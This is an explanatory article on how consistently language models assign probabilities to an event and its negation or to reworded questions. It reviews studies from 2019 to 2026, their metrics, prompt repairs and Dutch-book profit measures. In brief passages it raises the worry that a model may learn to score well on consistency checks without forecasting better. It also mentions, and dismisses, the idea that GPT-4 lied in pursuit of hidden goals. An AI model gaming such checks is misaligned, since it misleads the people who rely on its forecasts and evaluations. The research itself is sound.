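# Negation and paraphrase inconsistency in language model probability estimates

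## What it means for a model's probabilities to add up and match

A large language model will estimate the probability of almost any future event if asked, such as a candidate winning an election or two countries signing a treaty by June. Negation inconsistency occurs when the model's probabilities for an event happening and not happening don't add up to one. Paraphrase inconsistency occurs when the model gives different probabilities for the same question worded in two ways. Anyone can check for either before the outcome is known, which makes them useful tests for forecasts of events years away.

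Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, give the example of a model that assigns 0.5 to Donald Trump winning the US presidency and 0.7 to someone other than Trump winning it. At most one of these can happen, so the correct probabilities cannot add up to more than 1. The model's add up to 1.2, so at least one is off by 0.1 or more, whoever wins. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, point out that a check of this kind proves one of the forecasts wrong without revealing which. In this example, only the second number is wrong if Trump's chance is 0.5, only the first is wrong if his chance is 0.3, and both are wrong if it is 0.9.

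A set of probabilities is coherent when at least one probability distribution agrees with all of them. Probabilities of 0.5 for a statement and 0.7 for its negation are incoherent because they add up to more than 1. A bettor who could sell a $1 bet on each at those prices would collect $1.20 and pay out $1 whichever was true, an arrangement known as a Dutch book.

### Measuring the gaps

The negation gap is the distance between one and the sum of the two answers, |P(A) + P(not A) − 1|. In the presidential example it is 0.2. The signed negation gap drops the absolute value, so it is positive when the answers sum to more than one and negative when they sum to less. Fluri and colleagues write the unsigned gap equivalently as |P(A) − (1 − P(not A))|, which is perhaps easier to picture. In the example, the model's 0.7 for the complement implies 0.3 for the event, which is 0.2 away from the 0.5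 it gave directly.

Suppose a model answers four pairs of questions as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Event | P(A) | P(not A) | Signed negation gap | Negation gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.70 | +0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.50 | −0.20 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.25 | +0.15 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.75 | −0.15 | 0.15 |
| Mean | | | 0 | 0.175 |

This model is wrong on every pair, but its errors cancel, so the mean signed gap alone would make it look coherent. The signed average is still useful for detecting a bias in one direction. A model that favours "yes" whatever the question will assign too much probability to both halves of most pairs, so most of its signed gaps will be positive.

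Paleka and colleagues object that both versions of the gap are linear. The pairs (0.5, 0.6) and (0.89, 0.01) each have a sum that differs from 1 by 0.1. But in the second pair, the direct answer implies an 11% chance that the event fails, while the answer for the complement implies a 1% chance. For an insurer, those estimates of the risk differ by a factor of eleven. Their arbitrage metric, which is based on guaranteed trading profit, penalizes the second pair more heavily.

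The paraphrase gap is the difference between a model's probabilities for two wordings of the same question. If a model gives 0.30 to a bill passing this year and 0.42 to legislators approving it by 31 December, the paraphrase gap is 0.12. With more than two wordings, a tester needs a rule for combining the differences. Fluri and colleagues take the largest difference between any two wordings. If a third wording got 0.35, the largest difference would still be 0.12, while the average of the three pairwise differences would be 0.08. Adding wordings can increase the largest difference but never reduce it, so a result from three wordings is not directly comparable with a result from two.

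### Which number is the model's probability?

The definitions assume that the model has a probability to report, but a language model has no single stored probability for an event. Given a text, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), picks a token, appends it and repeats. This process produces a figure such as 0.7 in reply to a particular prompt, and another prompt may produce a different figure. *Are language models rational?* (2024), a philosophical paper, raises a deeper doubt about whether it makes sense to require a language model's degrees of belief to be coherent if it is unclear what a degree of belief would be for such a model.

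*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) treats coherence as a property of a model's responses, which may or may not correspond to "true" beliefs. That seems enough for most purposes, because anyone who plans around the probabilities is exposed to their contradictions either way.

A consistency test examines a forecaster, which is a model together with its prompt and settings, treated as a function from a question to a probability. Paleka and colleagues ran models with and without an instruction to reason step by step, and they count each version as a separate forecaster. The same forecaster may answer the same question differently because the choice of tokens is partly random. Zhu and Griffiths (2024) study that variation directly in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*.

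A verbalized probability is one that the model writes out as a number. Andrews and Sarkar, for instance, ask for a number between 0 and 1 with four decimal places. To get a first-token probability, the tester asks a yes-or-no question and reads the probabilities the model assigns to "yes" and "no" as the first token of its answer. If "yes" gets 0.54, "no" gets 0.36 and other tokens share the remaining 0.10, the tester divides 0.54 by 0.90, the combined probability of "yes" and "no", and records 0.60.

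That division makes "yes" and "no" sum to one within a single prompt, which does not show that the model is coherent. The negation gap compares "yes" with "yes" across two prompts. If the same model, asked whether the event will fail to happen, assigns 0.44 to "yes" and 0.36 to "no", its first-token probability for the complement is 0.55. The two "yes" probabilities then sum to 1.15. A tester who used the "no" from the first prompt as the probability of the complement would find a gap of zero for every model.

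Researchers must also choose whether to ask the two questions in one conversation or two. Paleka and colleagues put each question to the forecaster separately. Andrews and Sarkar also give every question its own session in their main experiment, because in ordinary use such questions come from users whose sessions share no context. When both questions are in one prompt, the model can subtract its first answer from 1. A small gap is then evidence that the model detected the relation and can do the subtraction, but much weaker evidence about the numbers two users would get if each asked only one question.

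### Coherence, calibration and accuracy

A forecaster is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, 70% of the events it gives a probability of 0.7 happen. Checking calibration requires knowing the outcomes, whereas coherence can be checked from the forecasts and the logical relations between the questions alone.

A forecaster can be coherent but still useless. Andrews and Sarkar imagine one that is certain every stock will rise by precisely 150%. Paleka and colleagues mention a case that matters more in practice, a forecaster that answers 50% to every question. Its answers for an event and its complement sum to one, and rewording a question never changes its answer, so both gaps are zero even though its answers carry no information. It can even be calibrated, because in a set that contains every event together with its complement, exactly half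 of the statements come true.

A forecaster can also be calibrated but incoherent. Suppose a forecaster assigns a probability of 0.5 to each of twenty events. For the first ten, it assigns 0.7 to each complement, and three of the events happen. For the other ten, it assigns 0.3 to each complement, and seven of the events happen. Ten of the twenty statements at 0.5 are then true, as are seven of the ten at 0.7 and three of the ten at 0.3. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated, even though every pair has a negation gap of 0.2.

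The signed gaps in this example average zero, as they must for any calibrated forecaster. Half of all statements in such a set come true, so a calibrated forecaster's probabilities must average one half, which makes the mean signed gap zero. A nonzero mean signed gap therefore proves that the forecaster is miscalibrated on the set as a whole, even before any event has resolved.

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between stated probabilities and outcomes coded 0 or 1. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. Always answering 0.5 scores 0.25 on any set of questions, and Paleka and colleagues exclude forecasters that score worse than that from their analysis.

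Removing half of the surplus from each number in an incoherent pair improves the pair's Brier score by a quarter of the squared gap, whatever the outcome. For the earlier pair of 0.5 and 0.7, this gives 0.4 and 0.6. The score falls from 0.37 to 0.36 if Trump wins, and from 0.17 to 0.16 if he loses. This improvement of 0.01 is small compared with the 0.25 scored by a forecaster who always answers 0.5, so a forecaster can be visibly incoherent and still fairly accurate.

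It also means that a shrinking gap alone is weak evidence of better forecasting. A model could close its gaps by moving all its estimates toward 50% and lose far more accuracy than the added consistency is worth. Paleka and colleagues similarly warn that a model may learn to score well on consistency without forecasting any better.

### When a gap is not an error

This test assumes that the second question is the exact complement of the first. One of Fluri and colleagues' pairs asks whether women will make up over half of the US Senate in 2035, and then whether they will make up half or less. If the second question had used "under half" instead, both statements would be false with exactly fifty women among the hundred senators, so a coherent forecaster's probabilities could sum to less than one. Overlapping statements can justify a sum above one. The presidential pair also has a small gap,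 since neither Trump nor anyone else wins in a year without a valid election. That gap can justify a sum below one, but not a sum of 1.2.

Paleka and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o write their related questions, including the detailed criteria for deciding each answer. A further model call then rejected pairs in which the second question's criteria did not negate the first's. This method scales to thousands of questions, but it relies on one model to interpret another's text correctly. Andrews and Sarkar need no such filter because they ask whether a stock's return "falls" or "does not fall" in a numerical range, which makes the two questions exact complements. However, few people phrase questions to a chatbot that way.

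Paraphrases are harder to check. Fluri and colleagues had GPT-4 write three for each question and removed invalid ones by hand, but they acknowledge that some of those left might describe different events. One of their published examples shows a mild form of this problem. The first wording is about whether the share of Cavendish bananas "in global exports" will fall below half "by 2035", while the second uses "worldwide banana exports" and "before 2035". Read strictly, the first could refer to exports of all goods, of which bananas are a tiny share, and "by 2035" may or may not include the year 2035 itself. Most people would understand the two wordings the same way, but a model whose estimates for them differ by a few points has not clearly made a mistake.

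Some questions end without an answer. A betting site, for example, voids its question about a match if rain cancels it. Suppose a forecaster gives 0.60 to the question "Will the home side win?" resolving "yes", and 0.35 to "Will the home side fail to win?" resolving "yes". The missing 0.05 may be the forecaster's probability that the match is cancelled. Paleka and colleagues allow for this by including a third outcome, "None", in their conditional questions, which ask how likely one thing is given another that may never occur. Andrews and Sarkar address it in the wording of their questions. When they ask about a stock's return on a day two, five or ten years ahead, they tell the model to assume that the stock is still listed and to put no probability on delisting.

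Rounding can account for very small gaps. A forecaster that means 33.5% and 66.5% but reports whole percentages will answer 34% and 67%.

### History: negation in language models, 2019 to 2023

Language models had trouble with negation before people began asking them for forecasts. In *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, Kassner and Schütze (2019) inserted words such as "not" into fill-in-the-blank sentences and compared the words that models supplied. BERT, a masked model (one that learns by filling in missing words), completed both "Birds can" and "Birds cannot" with "fly". On the largest group of about 20,000 facts, the top answer stayed the same under negation in 45% of cases for the larger version of BERT and in 89% for the worst of the five models. Singh, Goel and colleagues, in *Probing Negation in Language Models*, cite a similar result for RoBERTa, a related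 model that put "NATO" after both "Germany is a member of" and "Germany is not a member of". The models did register the word "not", since Singh and colleagues could tell from their internal activations whether a sentence contained it, with about 98% accuracy. But the activations that separated true statements from false ones did not flip when "not" was present. Singh and colleagues suggest this is because "The boy was born in America" and "The boy was not born in America" can both be true, of different boys, so training text contains the same completion after both openings and gives little indication of when the answer should change. Supervised training could help. After Kassner and Schütze trained BERT to sort true sentences from false in a small artificial corpus, it made no errors on unseen ones.

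In *Beyond Positive Scaling*, Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues (2023) tested whether larger models handle negation better. They built NeQA, a set of 1,718 two-choice questions containing a negation, and found that with plain prompts, three of four model families got worse at it as they grew. When the prompt included worked examples of step-by-step reasoning, accuracy rose steadily with size, and for some combinations of model and prompt it fell and then rose. In their explanation, a model that ignores "not" answers the question without it, so greater knowledge makes it wrong more often until it is large enough to take the negation into account. They measured accuracy on a sample of 100 questions, and these results cannot be converted into negation gaps. Betz and Richardson (2023), in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, measured probabilities in small models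 trained from scratch on an artificial language whose sentences only place two objects in order. They took a model's degree of belief in "a comes before b" to be the probability it gave to the symbol for "before" in the blank between a and b. The probabilities of complementary statements summed to one from the start, but other rules of probability, such as the multiplication rule, held poorly until the models had trained further on text they had generated themselves. The good result on negation owes much to the method, because the symbols for "before" and "after" competed for the same blank. Both probabilities therefore came from one prediction and had to sum to nearly one once the model had learned the grammar. This constraint does not apply to a forecaster that answers two separate questions in English.

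## GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on questions about the future

In 2023, Fluri and colleagues published the first measurements of negation and paraphrase gaps on forecasting questions. According to Paleka and colleagues, earlier consistency checks covered simple machine learning models, image models and chatbots, among other systems. Fluri and colleagues wanted a way to find errors in models whose answers nobody can grade, either because the model outperforms every human or because the outcome is decades away. Their three test cases were forecasting, chess and legal decisions.

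The tests used the March 2023 versions of two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, the company shut down that version of GPT-3.5-turbo on 13 September 2024 and that version of GPT-4 on 26 March 2026. The results are a baseline for later work but poor evidence of how consistent current models are.

### The questions and the prompt

For the negation test, Fluri and colleagues took 175 questions and their negations from Autocast, a dataset of thousands of questions from human forecasting tournaments, introduced in *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022). They dropped questions that would resolve before 2025, in case the models had seen the outcomes in training. In one pair, the first question is whether anyone who has spent more than a year in cryopreservation will be revived or emulated before 2200, and the second is whether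 no one will. Nobody knew the answers in 2023, so the experiment could not test whether the more consistent forecasts were also more accurate.

The paraphrase test used 104 Autocast questions and three GPT-4 paraphrases of each, for four wordings per question. One question is whether armed conflict between the United States and China will cause at least 100 deaths before 2050. Its paraphrases replace "deaths" with "fatalities", "casualties" and "lives". In military usage, casualties usually include the wounded, so a clash with 40 dead and 80 wounded would count under that wording but not under the other three. A forecaster could reasonably give that wording a slightly higher probability, and the test would record the difference as an inconsistency.

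Fluri and colleagues instructed the models to consider several views and intermediate estimates before writing a probability on the last line. The prompt included one worked example, about whether China's carbon dioxide emissions will peak before 2030. It gives arguments for "yes", then arguments for "no", and ends with 0.9. This is called one-shot chain-of-thought prompting because the prompt contains one example and the model writes out its reasoning before answering. Every forecast in the experiment followed such reasoning, so there is no comparison with direct answers. The example was about whether something would happen, so the models saw no demonstration of how to answer a negated question.

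Fluri and colleagues ran each question several times and used the median answer. They did this at two settings of temperature, which controls how much randomness enters the choice of each token. They ran each question three times at temperature 0, because OpenAI's models can vary slightly even at that setting, and six times at temperature 0.5. A median varies less than a single answer, so a user who asked each question once would probably see somewhat larger gaps than the published ones.

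### How large the gaps were

| Model | Temperature | Mean negation gap | Pairs above 0.2 | Mean paraphrase gap | Questions above 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0 | 0.34 | 52.6% | 0.21 | 30.8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.5 | 0.31 | 58.9% | 0.16 | 22.1% |
| GPT-4 | 0 | 0.10 | 10.9% | 0.13 | 12.5% |
| GPT-4 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 8.6% | 0.13 | 14.4% |

GPT-4 had smaller gaps than GPT-3.5-turbo on both tests. Fluri and colleagues call a gap above 0.2 a "strong" violation, which on the negation test means that the two answers sum to less than 0.8 or more than 1.2. At temperature 0, GPT-3.5-turbo had strong negation violations on 92 of the 175 pairs, compared with 19 for GPT-4.

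Fluri and colleagues inspected GPT-3.5-turbo's responses and found that many of its largest negation gaps came from misreading the question. The model sometimes missed the word "not" or otherwise took the question to be about the opposite event. In other cases it interpreted the negated question correctly but still gave the probability of the original event on the last line. With any of these mistakes, the model gives roughly the same probability p to the event and its complement, so the negation gap is about |2p − 1|. The gap is therefore about 0.9 when p is 0.05 and close to zero when p is 0.5.

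GPT-4 handled the negations correctly on this benchmark and had no group of very large gaps like GPT-3.5-turbo's. The fall in the mean gap from 0.34 to 0.10 therefore reflects better reading as well as any improvement in the estimates. Fluri and colleagues do not report how many pairs GPT-3.5-turbo misread, but misreading alone could account for the whole difference. If it misread 40% of the pairs, with an average gap of 0.7 on those, and matched GPT-4's 0.10 on the rest, its mean gap would be 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.34.

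GPT-4's remaining gap of 0.10 needs another explanation. Both models tended to answer in multiples of 5%, but Fluri and colleagues say rounding has an effect of at most 0.05 and consider GPT-4's gaps far too large for it to matter much. In a blog post about the paper, they attribute the failures to flaws in GPT-4's world model and reasoning, and think it very unlikely that the model was lying in pursuit of hidden goals. That seems right, but they give no breakdown of GPT-4's errors like the one for GPT-3.5-turbo. The published averages are also unsigned, so they don't show whether GPT-4's answers usually added up to too much or too little.

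### Why the paraphrase figure is inflated

GPT-4 had a larger gap under paraphrasing (0.13) than under negation (0.10). The two figures are not directly comparable, because the negation gap is the difference between two answers, while the paraphrase gap in this experiment is the largest difference among four.

Suppose a model answers the four wordings of a question with 0.20, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.40. Fluri and colleagues would record a paraphrase gap of 0.20, the difference between the highest and lowest answers. The six possible pairs of wordings differ by 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.05, 0.15 and 0.10, which average about 0.11. This average is the gap a tester would expect with only one paraphrase, and it is the fairer number to compare with a negation gap.

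The published means can be corrected in the same way without the individual answers. For any four answers in order, a ≤ b ≤ c ≤ d, the six pairwise differences add up to 3(d − a) + (c − b). Since c − b is between zero and d − a, the average difference is between one half and two thirds of the largest. GPT-4's 0.13 therefore corresponds to an average difference of 0.065 to 0.087 between two wordings, and GPT-3.5-turbo's 0.21 corresponds to 0.105 to 0.14. Each range is below that model's negation gap. On a like-for-like measure, both models were more consistent under rewording than under negation, although the comparison is rough because the two tests used separately drawn questions.

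The percentages of violations above 0.2 have the same problem. A question counts as a strong violation on the paraphrase test if the estimates for any of its six pairs of wordings differ by more than 0.2, whereas a negation question has only one pair that can fail. Fluri and colleagues acknowledge in the blog post that choosing equivalent thresholds for different checks is a design decision that later benchmarks should make in a more principled way.

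### How much was random

The answers to four wordings would differ somewhat even if the wording had no effect. To measure this random variation, Fluri and colleagues repeated the paraphrase test but asked each question four times in identical words. They kept everything else the same, including the use of medians. The largest difference exceeded 0.2 on about 6% of questions, compared with about 30% in the original test. They conclude that randomness explains less than 20% of the strong violations.

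However, the paper reports this control only for GPT-3.5-turbo. GPT-4 had strong violations on just 12.5% of the paraphrased questions. If its noise floor was also 6%, randomness would explain about half of those violations. GPT-4 may well have varied less than GPT-3.5-turbo, but the paper does not establish that, so the 20% figure may not apply to GPT-4. The negation test had no repeated-question control either.

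Fluri and colleagues argue that it is fair to count random variation as inconsistency, because nobody should rely on highly random answers for important decisions. This is reasonable for someone who asks a question once and acts on the answer. Separating the two causes matters more when looking for a remedy, since averaging repeated answers can reduce random variation but will not correct a model that reliably gives a higher probability to one wording.

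GPT-3.5-turbo's paraphrase gap was smaller at temperature 0.5 (0.16) than at temperature 0 (0.21), although more randomness might be expected to reduce consistency. The reason may be that three runs at temperature 0 mostly repeat the same reasoning, so the median keeps any mistake in it, while six runs at temperature 0.5 vary more in their reasoning and the median discards the extremes. Fluri and colleagues did not test this explanation, and they found no significant effect of temperature overall.

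### Prompting for consistency

Fluri and colleagues then tried to reduce the gaps by changing the prompt. They expected some method to work, but were more interested in whether fixing one kind of inconsistency would also reduce the others, because developers can only test and train on a finite list of checks.

In the negation repair, they told the model that it was taking part in a test of consistency under negation. They instructed it to write out the opposite question first, consider both questions as it reasoned, and make sure that if it answered p, its answer to the opposite question was 1 − p. They also replaced the worked example with one that writes out the opposite of the question about a female majority in the US Senate in 2035, notes that women held 25 of the 100 seats in 2023, discusses the trend, and arrives at 10% for the original question and 90% for the opposite.

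This should help because both prompts lead to the same pair of questions. Whether a user asks about the event or its complement, the model writes down the other one before it estimates anything.

The rule about p and 1 − p applies only within a single response, so the instruction does not force the negation gap to zero. Suppose the model is asked for the probability of a female majority and answers 0.10, which it gives alongside 0.90 for the opposite. In a separate session, it is asked whether women will hold half the seats or fewer and answers 0.84, which implies 0.16 for a majority. The probabilities within each response add up to one, but the two final answers, 0.10 and 0.84, add up to 0.94, leaving a negation gap of 0.06.

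To try to fix paraphrase inconsistency, Fluri and colleagues told the model to first rewrite the question as a short, simple "canonical" version that kept all the relevant information, then answer that version and give the same number for the original. If the model reduced all four wordings to the same canonical question, it would in effect answer one question four times, and its answers would differ only by random variation.

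These are the results at temperature 0:

| Model | Prompt | Mean negation gap | Pairs above 0.2 | Mean paraphrase gap | Questions above 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Original | 0.34 | 52.6% | 0.21 | 30.8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Opposite question first | 0.25 | 37.1% | 0.28 | 41.3% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Canonical paraphrase first | 0.33 | 44.0% | 0.26 | 37.5% |
| GPT-4 | Original | 0.10 | 10.9% | 0.13 | 12.5% |
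| GPT-4 | Opposite question first | 0.06 | 2.9% | 0.17 | 17.3% |
| GPT-4 | Canonical paraphrase first | 0.13 | 12.6% | 0.13 | 14.4% |

Deriving the opposite question first reduced the negation gap in both models. GPT-4's strong violations fell from 19 pairs to 5. The new worked example also ended in 0.1 instead of 0.9, which may explain part of the improvement. But Andrews and Sarkar found a related effect in newer models in 2026. When they put an event and its complement in the same query, the guaranteed profits from trading against the models fell significantly.

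The same prompt widened GPT-4's paraphrase gap from 0.13 to 0.17 and raised its strong violations from 13 questions to 18. This change was small and did not appear at temperature 0.5, where the mean gap stayed at 0.13 and strong violations fell from 14.4% to 9.6%. The evidence of harm to GPT-3.5-turbo is stronger because its paraphrase gap rose at both temperatures, from 0.21 to 0.28 and from 0.16 to 0.18. Fluri and colleagues claim only "a small bit of evidence" that improving one check does not necessarily improve consistency in general. That claim holds at both temperatures, since the mean paraphrase gap did not fall in any of the four comparisons. Paleka and colleagues later reached a similar conclusion on a larger benchmark, where repairing one kind of inconsistency did not reliably reduce the others.

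Having the models answer a canonical paraphrase of each question did not reduce the mean paraphrase gap, which stayed at 0.13 for GPT-4 and rose to 0.26 for GPT-3.5-turbo. The means barely changed at temperature 0.5. Fluri and colleagues found that the model often failed to derive the same canonical version from different wordings. A yes-or-no question has essentially one opposite but many short, simple phrasings, so two prompts are less likely to lead to the same text with paraphrasing than with negation. Fluri and colleagues also suspect that the extra instructions confused the model, and they think a better prompt probably exists.

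### What two models can show about scale

GPT-4, the more capable model, had smaller gaps on both tests. This was the first evidence that negation and paraphrase gaps in forecasts shrink as models improve. Fluri and colleagues took it as a hint that improving a model's general capability also makes it more consistent.

The comparison between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 is weak evidence about scale in particular, because two models are too few to separate the effect of size from that of training data or training method. The negation comparison also depends heavily on GPT-3.5-turbo's misreadings. A larger model that reads "not" correctly will have a much smaller gap even if its estimates are no steadier. Once a model reads every question correctly, making it larger cannot reduce the gap any further in this way.

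The paraphrase comparison avoids most of this problem, and GPT-4's advantage there is smaller. At temperature 0.5, GPT-3.5-turbo had strong violations on 23 of the 104 questions and GPT-4 on 15, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 also wrote the paraphrases, and Fluri and colleagues point out that a model may do better on questions resembling its own output, so the test may understate GPT-4's errors. GPT-4 showed no clear improvement on their more complex check of Bayes' rule.

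Fluri and colleagues' chess experiments test the relationship between strength and consistency more cleanly, because they could make one engine stronger while holding the rest fixed. Leela Chess Zero evaluates a position by searching through possible continuations, and it plays better with more search. Its evaluation should stay about the same after it plays its own recommended move. When the search was increased eightfold, from 400 to 3,200 nodes, the share of positions where the evaluation changed by more than 0.1 (on a scale from −1 to 1) fell from 2.6% to 0.5%.

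However, engines of equal strength were not equally consistent. Fluri and colleagues tuned two versions of another engine, Stockfish, to play at Leela's level. Swapping the two players' positions should not affect the evaluation, but it changed the evaluation by more than 0.25 in 4.7% of cases for the version with a neural network and 1.4% for the version with handcrafted rules. The handcrafted version searched about fifty times as many nodes to reach the same strength, which probably explains much of its advantage. Searching more nodes is different from adding parameters to a language model, so these rates do not predict how fast a language model's inconsistencies would shrink as it grows. An equivalent test for language models would compare several sizes of one model, trained on the same data in the same way.

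## Fifteen recent models on stock returns

Andrews and Sarkar (2026) tested fifteen models, including versions of Claude, GPT-5.6 and Gemini, on forecasts about daily stock returns and collected 365,100 answers. About 95% came from GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model whose weights anyone can download. The comparison between models uses 1,400 answers from each of the other fourteen.

### The fourteen events

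Andrews and Sarkar drew 50 trading dates between 15 August and 23 December 2025 and two stocks for each date, giving 100 "stock-days". This period starts ten days after GPT-OSS-120B was released, so its training data cannot include the outcomes. For each stock-day, the model received the previous 60 daily returns, divided by their standard deviation, without the company's name, and had to forecast the next day's return.

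In these units, a return falls into one of four ranges: below −1, −1 to 0, 0 to 1, and 1 or above. Four ranges make 16 combinations. Two are trivial (none of the ranges and all of them), which leaves 14 events, or seven pairs of an event and its complement. One pair, for example, is the return falling below −1 and the return not falling below −1. The models answered each question in a separate session. GPT-OSS-120B answered the full set five times and the other models once.

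### De Finetti's theorem and guaranteed profit

The Dutch book described earlier used one pair of bets. In 1937 the mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that, for any finite set of events, a forecaster's probabilities agree with at least one probability distribution exactly when no combination of bets at those probabilities guarantees the forecaster a loss. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) presents this result as a basis for testing language models.

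If the probabilities agree with some distribution, every bet at those prices has an expected profit of zero under that distribution, so no bet can win in every outcome. Conversely, any contradiction among the answers, however many events it involves, gives a bettor a sure profit, so a search over all combinations of bets will find it. Andrews points out that a model that passes this search cannot fail any other coherence test on the same answers.

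To measure the size of a contradiction, Andrews and Sarkar calculate the largest profit a bettor can guarantee per unit staked. Let pᵢ be the model's probability for event i and bᵢ the bettor's stake on it, which is negative if the bettor sells the bet instead of buying it. If Mᵢⱼ is 1 when event i happens in outcome j and 0 when it does not, the bettor's profit in outcome j is

Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ).

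The bettor chooses stakes whose absolute sizes add up to at most 1 to maximize the lowest profit across all outcomes. If the model is coherent, that maximum is zero.

This profit is also a distance. For any coherent forecast of the same events, find the event on which it differs most from the model's answers. The coherent forecast with the smallest such difference is the nearest one, and the difference equals the guaranteed profit. The proof has three steps:

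1. Replace the worst outcome for the bettor with the worst probability distribution over outcomes. This changes nothing, because an average cannot be lower than the lowest value in it.
2. Let the bettor choose the stakes after seeing that distribution. By the minimax theorem, the bettor gains nothing from the change of order.
3. Against a known distribution, the bettor does best by putting the whole stake on the event whose price is furthest from its probability. The profit per unit is then the size of that difference.

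For a single complement pair, the profit is half the negation gap. If the two probabilities add up to 1 + g, with g positive, a bettor who sells half a unit of each collects (1 + g)/2 and pays out 1/2 whichever event happens, for a profit of g/2. Lowering both of the model's numbers by g/2 gives a coherent pair, so the nearest coherent forecast is at most g/2 away. The guaranteed profit equals that distance, so no other strategy does better. If the probabilities add up to less than 1, the bettor buys half a unit of each and makes half the shortfall. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the example of an agent whose degree of belief is 0.51 in both a statement and its negation. The agent pays $1.02 for two $1 wagers that together return exactly $1. The loss is 2 cents on two units, or 0.01 per unit, which is half of the 0.02 gap.

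This measure is linear, like the negation gap. It gives a profit of 0.05 for both (0.5, 0.6) and (0.89, 0.01), the pairs Paleka and colleagues used to argue for their arbitrage metric.

### The profit covers more than negation

The reported profits cover every relation among the fourteen events, so they don't measure negation gaps alone. Andrews and Sarkar print one unusually incoherent set of answers in which the model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to one between −1 and 1. The first two should add up to the third, but their sum is 0.7833. A bettor who buys a third of a unit of each narrow range and sells a third of a unit of the wide one makes 0.011 in every outcome. This profit would be possible even if the model's probabilities for each event and its complement added up to 1.

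However, the profit limits how large the negation gap can be. Adding events to a set never lowers the guaranteed profit, so the profit on all fourteen events is at least as large as the profit on any one pair. A pair's profit is half its gap, so no pair's gap can be more than twice the reported profit.

The three probabilities in that example equal 24/60, 23/60 and 49/60, and the model had seen 60 past returns. It looks as if the model counted the returns in each range and made a mistake in at least one session, since 24 and 23 make 47, not 49. Someone asking about an election or a treaty usually can't supply a table for the model to count from, so questions about stock returns are an easier test of coherence than most forecasting questions, at least for a model that counts carefully.

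### Results across the models

GPT-OSS-120B was the most coherent of the fifteen models, with a mean profit of 0.0021 per unit staked (95% confidence interval 0.0015 to 0.0027). The profit was at least 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days and at least 0.01 on 6. Rounding cannot explain these profits, because the models reported probabilities to four decimal places, and rounding at that level can produce a profit of at most 0.00005. Mistral Small 3.2 was the least coherent, with a mean profit of 0.199.

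By the ceiling above, the largest of GPT-OSS-120B's seven negation gaps was at most 0.004 on average, while Mistral Small 3.2's could have been as large as 0.40. In 2023, GPT-4 had a mean negation gap of 0.10 on tournament questions, but the subject matter differs too much to treat the two results as a measure of progress.

The models differed much less in accuracy, with Brier scores from 0.197 to 0.216. Next-day returns are very hard to predict, so models can do little better than the historical frequencies. If returns followed a normal distribution, a forecaster who knew only that would score about 0.205 on these events. Small contradictions also reduce accuracy only slightly. Removing a negation gap of 0.02 improves the Brier score for that pair by only 0.0001.

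Even so, the more coherent models tended to be more accurate. The rank correlation between the two measures was 0.91, where 1 would mean an identical order. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 showed a statistically clear difference in profit, but only 32 did in Brier score. Memorization may explain part of the correlation, because several of the models have training data from after the sample period, and a model that had memorized a stock's return would do well on both measures. Memorization cannot explain the coherence of GPT-OSS-120B, which was released before the period began.

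### Size and release date

Coherence did not consistently improve with size or release date across the fifteen models. GPT-OSS-120B, released in August 2025, was more coherent than every later model in the test, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It was also more coherent than Qwen3-235B-A22B, which has roughly twice as many parameters. Size may still matter among otherwise similar models, since GPT-OSS-120B was more coherent than GPT-OSS-20B, the smaller model in the same family, but that is only one comparison.

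Andrews and Sarkar did not design the experiment to isolate either factor. They kept each provider's default reasoning setting, so the models differed in how much they reasoned as well as in size and training. They caution that the ranking might change under a different prompt. They had picked GPT-OSS-120B for closer study because it seemed unusually coherent in early tests on other data. Their remaining experiments therefore describe the most coherent of the fifteen models, and the others may respond differently to the same changes.

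### Asking about related events together

When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about an event and its complement in the same query, guaranteed profits fell significantly. Asking about all fourteen events in one query reduced them almost to zero, and what remained was about as large as rounding would produce. Because some of the events were combinations of others, having them all in one query meant the model could make its probabilities consistent.

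In another version, Andrews and Sarkar paired events that were neither complementary nor nested, and incoherence rose significantly compared with separate questions. Grouping alone therefore does not explain the improvement. The model seems to do better when the paired questions have a relation it can use, and worse when the second question is a distraction.

This is useful to someone who can list all the related events in advance. Andrews and Sarkar do not expect ordinary users to ask for a whole panel, but they think the result may point to better ways to train models.

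More complicated relations also made the model less coherent. Andrews and Sarkar asked about two stocks on the same day, first separately and then jointly, such as the chance that both returns fall below −1. Including the joint events raised the guaranteed profit by 0.0024. Adding events would probably raise the profit anyway, so they also compared sets of equal size. One kind of set contained the probability that stock A's return falls in a given range, and the four joint probabilities that it does so while stock B's return falls in each of the four ranges. The joint probabilities must add up to the probability for stock A alone. The other kind of set used different ranges for stock A in its four joint questions, which removed that constraint. Profits were 0.001 higher on the constrained sets, and 0.002 higher in a similar test with two days instead of two stocks.

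Questions about a single day's return two, five and ten years ahead gave mean profits of 0.0080, 0.0070 and 0.0077, each more than three times the mean for questions about the next day. Profits did not increase steadily with distance.

### Information and irrelevant remarks

Extra information sometimes made the answers less coherent. Profits rose when Andrews and Sarkar named the company, and rose further when they added a news headline about it. Profits fell when they included the number of past returns in each range, but rose sharply when they told the model to count those returns itself, use the proportions as starting estimates, and apply its judgment.

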